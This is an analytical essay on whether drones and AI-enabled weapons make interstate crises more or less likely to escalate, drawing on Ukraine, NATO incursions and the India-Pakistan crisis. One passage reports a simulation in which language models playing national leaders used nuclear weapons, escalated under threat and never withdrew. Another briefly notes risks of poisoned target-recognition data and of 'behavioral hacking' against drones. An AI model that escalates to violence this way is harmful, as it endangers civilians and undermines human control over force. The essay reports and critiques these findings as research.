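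NATO has had to adapt to shorter decision times before. Until 1978 its analysts thought the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave allied leaders a week to decide on a response. When the estimate fell to 14 days, leaving four for the decision, NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. Lin-Greenberg suggests delegating authority in a similar way for AI-enabled warfare, though he concedes that junior commanders might then use force when their governments would not want them to. This is in tension with his case for restraint, because the strikes on Iran stopped only because Trump had the final decision, and delegation is meant to let commanders act without waiting for a leader to decide.

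Lin-Greenberg also worries about deception. A rival could use AI to fake orders from an allied commander, or corrupt the data used to train target-recognition software so that it mistakes a civilian building for a military one. He sees benefits as well. AI can search reconnaissance images faster and with fewer analysts, which could help the part of his drone argument that relies on good intelligence. But many AI systems give little insight into how they reached a conclusion, whereas an officer can ask an analyst to justify one. He returned to the benefits and challenges in *Wrestling with Killer Robots* (2021), a case study published by MIT. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) examined how AI affects crisis decisions and noted that little research existed on whether it changes military decision-making.

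His most useful reply to the flash-war argument is in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an essay about crises in general. He argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because leaders decide how to respond to each provocation and often look for a way out. In January 2024, an Iranian-backed drone attack killed three US soldiers without starting a US-Iran war. That April, Iran attacked Israel with many drones and missiles, and those two states also avoided a full-scale war.

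The argument suggests a limit on flash war if it extends to autonomous weapons, though that extension is an inference. Drones may exchange fire without anyone's approval, but they eventually run out of ammunition, and a government must still act to call up reserves or begin a bombing campaign. A clash at machine speed might therefore end as a skirmish, leaving leaders to decide how to respond.

Leaders could find a way out of past crises partly because their forces understood their intentions. Scharre thinks more autonomy would have made the Cuban missile crisis more brittle. A commander can tell people to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. People sometimes get this wrong, as the Soviet officers did when they fired without Moscow's permission. But that was one decision about one aircraft, and both governments had time to deal with it before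 anyone fired again.

### Intent and responsibility

If a rival shoots down an autonomous reconnaissance drone, the case for restraint should be much the same as for a remotely piloted one, because nobody has died and the owner can still choose to say nothing. Cases in which the autonomous drone does the shooting are harder.

A government trying to prevent another attack needs to know whether the first was intentional. When a remote pilot fires, someone has at least chosen to fire. With an autonomous weapon, the victim cannot see how much of the decision was automated, and Horowitz points out that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident. A government that blames a flawed algorithm might be telling the truth or hiding a deliberate attack. If the victim rejects a true explanation, it will respond to an accident as though it were an act of war. Blaming the algorithm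 could still be useful, because a victim that wants to avoid a fight can accept the excuse without fully believing it, though the excuse will probably work less well the second time.

Responsibility for an attack by an autonomous weapon is easier to establish than intent. Scharre holds that the person who uses the weapon must still answer for the lawfulness of the attack. The victim can therefore blame that person without knowing whether they foresaw what the weapon would do. Horowitz suggests an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings between their navies. States would share information about their autonomous systems and could notify one another of accidents. He expects this to work best in peacetime, so governments would need to make it routine before a crisis began.

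Designers could also program restraint into the weapon, for example by forbidding a drone to fire in response to the loss of another drone. Unlike a soldier, it would never break that rule out of anger. But a rival that worked out the rule could shoot down one drone after another without fear of the others firing back. Scharre calls this kind of exploitation "behavioral hacking." More dependable restraint is easier to exploit, unless people can intervene to change the rule.

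Where the clash happens may matter more than any of this. If autonomous drones destroy only one another over an empty stretch of sea, nobody dies, and Lin-Greenberg's reasons for restraint should mostly still apply. If one of the drones hits a crewed ship and kills people aboard, the desire for revenge returns, and the attacker's lack of a pilot is unlikely to lessen it much.

### Human caution and machine leaders

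Christopher Whyte, of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), has tested how people behave when AI plays a larger part in a crisis. For *Bolts from the Blue*, which the VCU Wilder School summarizes, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some had no AI, some had it as an adviser, and the rest took part in a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions. Those with an AI adviser behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis, while those in the crisis where AI was in charge hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

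In another study, described by the VCU Wilder School, the AI belonged to the attacker. Whyte asked almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia to respond to foreign interference in an election. He told them the attack came from human hackers, from hackers assisted by AI, or from an AI program running the whole operation. The AI-run attack again made most people hesitate and ask for more information. But a small group, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession, took risks and ignored their training. Experience and education helped people deal with the AI-assisted hackers, but made no difference when AI was directing the attack.

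These results favour restraint only if nothing else happens while people stop to ask questions. An officer who waits for more intelligence before retaliating for a lost drone gives diplomats time to work, but if the officer's own drones are already exchanging fire, waiting lets them continue. Whyte's second study concerned election interference, so it gives only indirect evidence about military retaliation.

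In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) tested AI in the role of leaders rather than in weapons. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The moral taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop the models from using them, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

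The models in Payne's simulation chose what to threaten and how far to go, while the software in a weapon performs a narrow task, such as identifying whether an object is a target, within limits that people have set in advance. We can therefore infer little from the simulation about whether a patrol drone would fire on the wrong radar. It is more relevant to a government that asks a language model for advice after losing a drone. If the model never recommended backing down, officers might find it harder to defend the mild responses that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams chose.

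## What Ukraine and other recent conflicts show

The war between Russia and Ukraine has involved more drones than any earlier war, but it is an imperfect test of Lin-Greenberg's theory. He told MIT News that drones are revolutionary in crises, "which fall below the threshold of war." In a crisis, a government can still decide whether a lost aircraft is worth fighting over. Russia and Ukraine are already fighting, so losing one more drone changes little.

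The war can still show whether drones help a conflict spread, especially to NATO. At the start of December 2026, Russia and NATO were not at war, although drones had crossed NATO's borders many times. Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict this, but so would the belief that nuclear weapons deter the two sides from fighting each other, whatever aircraft they fly.

### A drone raid on nuclear bombers

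On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in an operation called Spider's Web, using 117 drones by its own count. Planning had begun more than 18 months earlier, according to *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks, whose Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying. Once the trucks were near the bases, operators used Russia's mobile phone network to launch the drones, as *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts.

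People flew the drones remotely. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, AI took over and guided them along a planned route to the target. The drones were therefore AI-enabled weapons, but people had chosen the targets.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. Feldstein (2026), in *Why the Pentagon Was So Spooked About the B–1 Bombers in England*, says 12 were destroyed. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, says only about 15 were hit. Ukraine also said it had attacked Tu-160 bombers, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no satellite or video evidence that any were destroyed.

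The percentages also depend largely on whether an estimate includes damaged aircraft and whether it leaves out bombers that were already unfit to fly. Ukraine put the figure at 34% of Russia's missile-carrying bombers, while Feldstein writes that Russia lost 20% of its operational long-range bombers. Forty-one aircraft would be about a third of the 126 bombers that CSIS counted in the whole fleet, and 12 would be about a tenth, though some of the aircraft hit were not bombers.

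The nuclear danger came from the choice of target. Ukraine attacked even though Russian doctrine had threatened a nuclear response to attacks of this kind, as *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 2-9, 2025* (2025), thought a Russian tactical nuclear strike unlikely but "likelier than it was before June 1." The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was less worried about the nuclear balance because Russia still had hundreds of other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

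Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. On 6 June it attacked Ukrainian cities with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles, and its defence ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts." Russia had been bombing Ukraine for more than three years, so it is hard to know how much of the attack would have happened anyway.

Spider's Web is good evidence for the moral hazard Lin-Greenberg describes. Ukraine could hardly have sent crewed aircraft thousands of miles across Russia, and the drones it used cost less than $1,000 each. The raid is weaker evidence for his argument about restraint, because Russia had reasons to avoid nuclear war unrelated to drones and had already committed much of its conventional force.

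The raid also exposes a gap in *Evaluating Escalation*, where Lin-Greenberg ranks military actions by how present and visible the attacker's means are. A small drone launched from a parked truck would rank low on both, yet its target was part of Russia's nuclear forces. In describing the limits of his predictions, MIT News says that leaders might use drones against new targets and provoke responses that quickly grow into broad wars. Lin-Greenberg wrote about Ukraine's weapons on 13 June 2025, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that the MIT Security Studies Program lists as *Ukraine's smart munitions deliver a punch—and a warning about the future of warfare*.

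Other states can copy the method. In *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, Horowitz argued that almost any state or militant group could now carry out cheap precision strikes. In October 2026 the United States abruptly flew a dozen B-1 bombers out of RAF Fairford in England, where they had been supporting its air war against Iran. According to Feldstein, intelligence suggested that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to launch armed drones from unmarked vans a quarter of a mile from the fence. The targets would have included the bombers and several hundred American personnel.

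An attack on Fairford would have been horizontal escalation, because it would have extended the war with Iran to British soil. Lin-Greenberg's experiments have little bearing on such a case, because they tested how a state responds after losing a drone. At Fairford the United States stood to lose people and a quarter of its B-1 fleet. A state whose bombers are vulnerable on the ground also has a reason to use them early, and Horowitz associates this pressure to strike first with strategic instability.

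### Drones and jets over NATO territory

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot several of them down. Later that month three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. MIT News presents this contrast as part of a global pattern in which countries respond differently to drones than to crewed aircraft.

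The contrast fits Lin-Greenberg's prediction of amplified aggression towards drones. Russia did not retaliate for the drones it lost, which also fits remote-controlled restraint. But Russia said it had not meant to attack Poland, and retaliating would have undercut that claim.

There are other reasons to shoot at a drone and spare a jet. A one-way attack drone may hit a house if nobody stops it, while a jet's pilot can see an interceptor alongside, answer the radio and turn back. NATO governments also knew that killing a Russian pilot could start a much more serious crisis, which is Lin-Greenberg's explanation. We can't tell from the September incidents how much each of these motives mattered. His wargame on intruding aircraft separates them somewhat better, because the drone and the jet were both armed and heading towards the same base.

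The diplomatic responses were more alike than the military ones. Poland and Estonia each asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can request when it feels threatened. It was easier to open fire on the drones because they had no crew, but Poland still treated them as a serious matter.

By late 2026 such incidents had become frequent, and some of the drones were Ukrainian. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reported that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night of 10–11 November, while Ukraine was attacking Russia. Officials in all three countries told people to take shelter. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania but missed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

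Ukraine depends on NATO countries for weapons and money, so it would be very unlikely to retaliate if they shot down one of its drones. These incidents therefore add to the number of dangerous encounters without testing whether a rival would show restraint. The drones can also be hard to identify. On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder had come from or whether anything had destroyed it (Cole 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

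Poland had two encounters with Russian aircraft and missiles in the same month. On 20 November three objects, probably two missiles and a jet-powered drone, crossed its border. The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026) reported that Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz thought the timing was deliberate, because Ukraine's allies were about to hold military exercises in Poland. He was judging intent from the circumstances, and neither a missile nor a drone carries a pilot who could be questioned.

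Three nights later another Russian drone flew into Poland. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, the Polish military authorized a shootdown but held fire when the drone turned east. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* adds that commanders considered the safety of civilians on the ground. So states do not automatically fire on drones. The officers had time to see where this one was going, and the danger from falling wreckage gave them a reason to wait.

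These incidents match Lin-Greenberg's prediction of frequent clashes that stay small, but they do not show that the total risk has fallen. Nobody knows how many crewed flights the drones replaced. Many of the drones were probably headed for targets in Ukraine or Russia, and any that crossed a border by mistake added an incident that no leader chose.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan was closer to the situation Lin-Greenberg's theory describes. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they were not at war when the crisis began. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked sites there on 7 May with missiles and other weapons, many of them launched from crewed aircraft. Pakistan shot down some Indian jets.

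Large drone attacks followed over the next two days. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, while Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harops. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

The order of events shows that drones did not start the crisis. It is harder to establish whether they limited it. For two days drones served as new rungs on the escalation ladder, letting both governments attack each other without sending pilots across the border. But the two sides then escalated to missile attacks on air bases, and some of the drones may even have made those attacks easier. India said it had disabled an air-defence radar at Lahore on 8 May, much as Azerbaijan had used Harops against Armenian radars.

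American pressure on both sides to stop, and each government's ability to tell its public that it had hit back, probably did more than drones to end the fighting. On the day of the ceasefire, the South Asia specialist Christopher Clary gave an interview headlined "Neither India Or Pakistan Desire Full-Scale War." If that was true, the crisis might have stayed limited without drones.

The lost jets complicate the comparison between drones and crewed aircraft. India did not at first admit losing any, and it said that all its pilots were safe. In 2019, by contrast, Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot and the loss was public. A government can apparently stay silent about losing a crewed aircraft too, as long as the enemy does not capture the crew.

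### Deaths and the choice of weapon

Lin-Greenberg has used two attacks from 2024 to argue that leaders can avoid accidental wars. The attacks also help show whether governments respond to the weapon used or to the deaths it causes. Iranian-backed militias had attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times since October 2023, often with drones, and the United States had answered with occasional limited strikes. When a drone killed three US soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

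The attackers and their weapons had hardly changed, so the deaths most likely explain the larger response, though the earlier attacks may also have worn down American patience. President Biden still did not bomb Iran itself, which suggests that deaths raise the pressure to retaliate but do not determine how far a government will go.

In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in retaliation for an air strike in Damascus that had killed senior Iranian officers. Israel and its partners intercepted almost all of them, and nobody died. Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. It is hard to believe that the reply would have been so small if the missiles had killed hundreds of people. But Iran fired ballistic missiles as well as drones, so we cannot conclude from this case that drones in particular made Israel more restrained.

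That restraint ended in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran with crewed aircraft and with drones and explosives that its intelligence service, Mossad, had hidden there. According to Feldstein, the operation killed Iran's highest-ranking officer, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and a leading nuclear scientist. Even if drones killed some of these men, their use did not keep Iran from responding with waves of missiles in a war that lasted 12 days.

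These cases support Lin-Greenberg's view that deaths drive retaliation. His suggestion that a drone attack is less of an affront looks doubtful when the drone kills soldiers or commanders.

### How autonomous the drones are

AI has made Ukraine's drones more effective, mainly by helping them reach their targets. A person usually finds the target and decides to attack. Software can then steer the drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar says that with such systems it often takes one or two drones to hit a target, compared with eight or nine before.

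In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) discussed in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had not yet appeared. By June, Small Wars Journal had run the headline "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers." A few such attacks would show that the technology works, but not that armies had given up control over most attacks. Commanders still decide where to send the drones and what kinds of target to look for.

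Lee (2026) argues in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* that AI is increasing the use of drones, their impact and the speed at which the technology changes. More reliable drones could make leaders still more willing to use force, even if a person approves every shot.

The war in Ukraine is a poor guide to the danger of flash war because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting. An autonomous drone that attacks the wrong trench in eastern Ukraine does not start a war. If an armed drone strayed into Estonia and made the same mistake, it could kill people in a country at peace. Software that lets drones navigate without a radio link might make them stray less often, but a stray drone would be more dangerous if it could choose its own targets.

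### Growing used to drones

Governments may react mildly to drones because they have become used to them. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* argues that new weapons come to seem normal once a state has used them. It draws on Russia's use of missiles and glide bombs in Ukraine, so applying the idea to drones is an inference.

If governments show restraint because they are used to losing drones, early losses should have caused more trouble than later ones. If they show restraint because drones carry no crew, their reactions should have been mild from the start. The Cold War record favours the second explanation, which is Lin-Greenberg's, because Washington was already staying silent about drones it had lost over communist countries. The 2019 crisis with Iran also fits poorly with the first explanation, since the United States had been losing drones for decades by then and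 still came within minutes of air strikes.

NATO's experience gives more support to the idea that states react less strongly as they get used to incursions. Poland asked for formal consultations after the incursion of September 2025, but by November 2026 a drone over the border usually led to an alert and fighter jets being scrambled. The comparison is rough because about 20 drones entered Poland on that first night and far fewer came in each later incursion. Habit may also calm encounters with crewed aircraft. NATO pilots have escorted Russian jets near the Baltic states for years, and both sides know what to expect. But repetition can also make states less tolerant, as CNAS suggested of India and as Lin-Greenberg expects after repeated losses.

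Whether restraint comes from the absence of a crew or from habit matters most for new weapons. An autonomous drone has no crew, so Lin-Greenberg's explanation implies that a state would show restraint the first time it lost one. If restraint comes from habit, the first few incidents would be the most dangerous, because neither government would yet know what the other regarded as normal.
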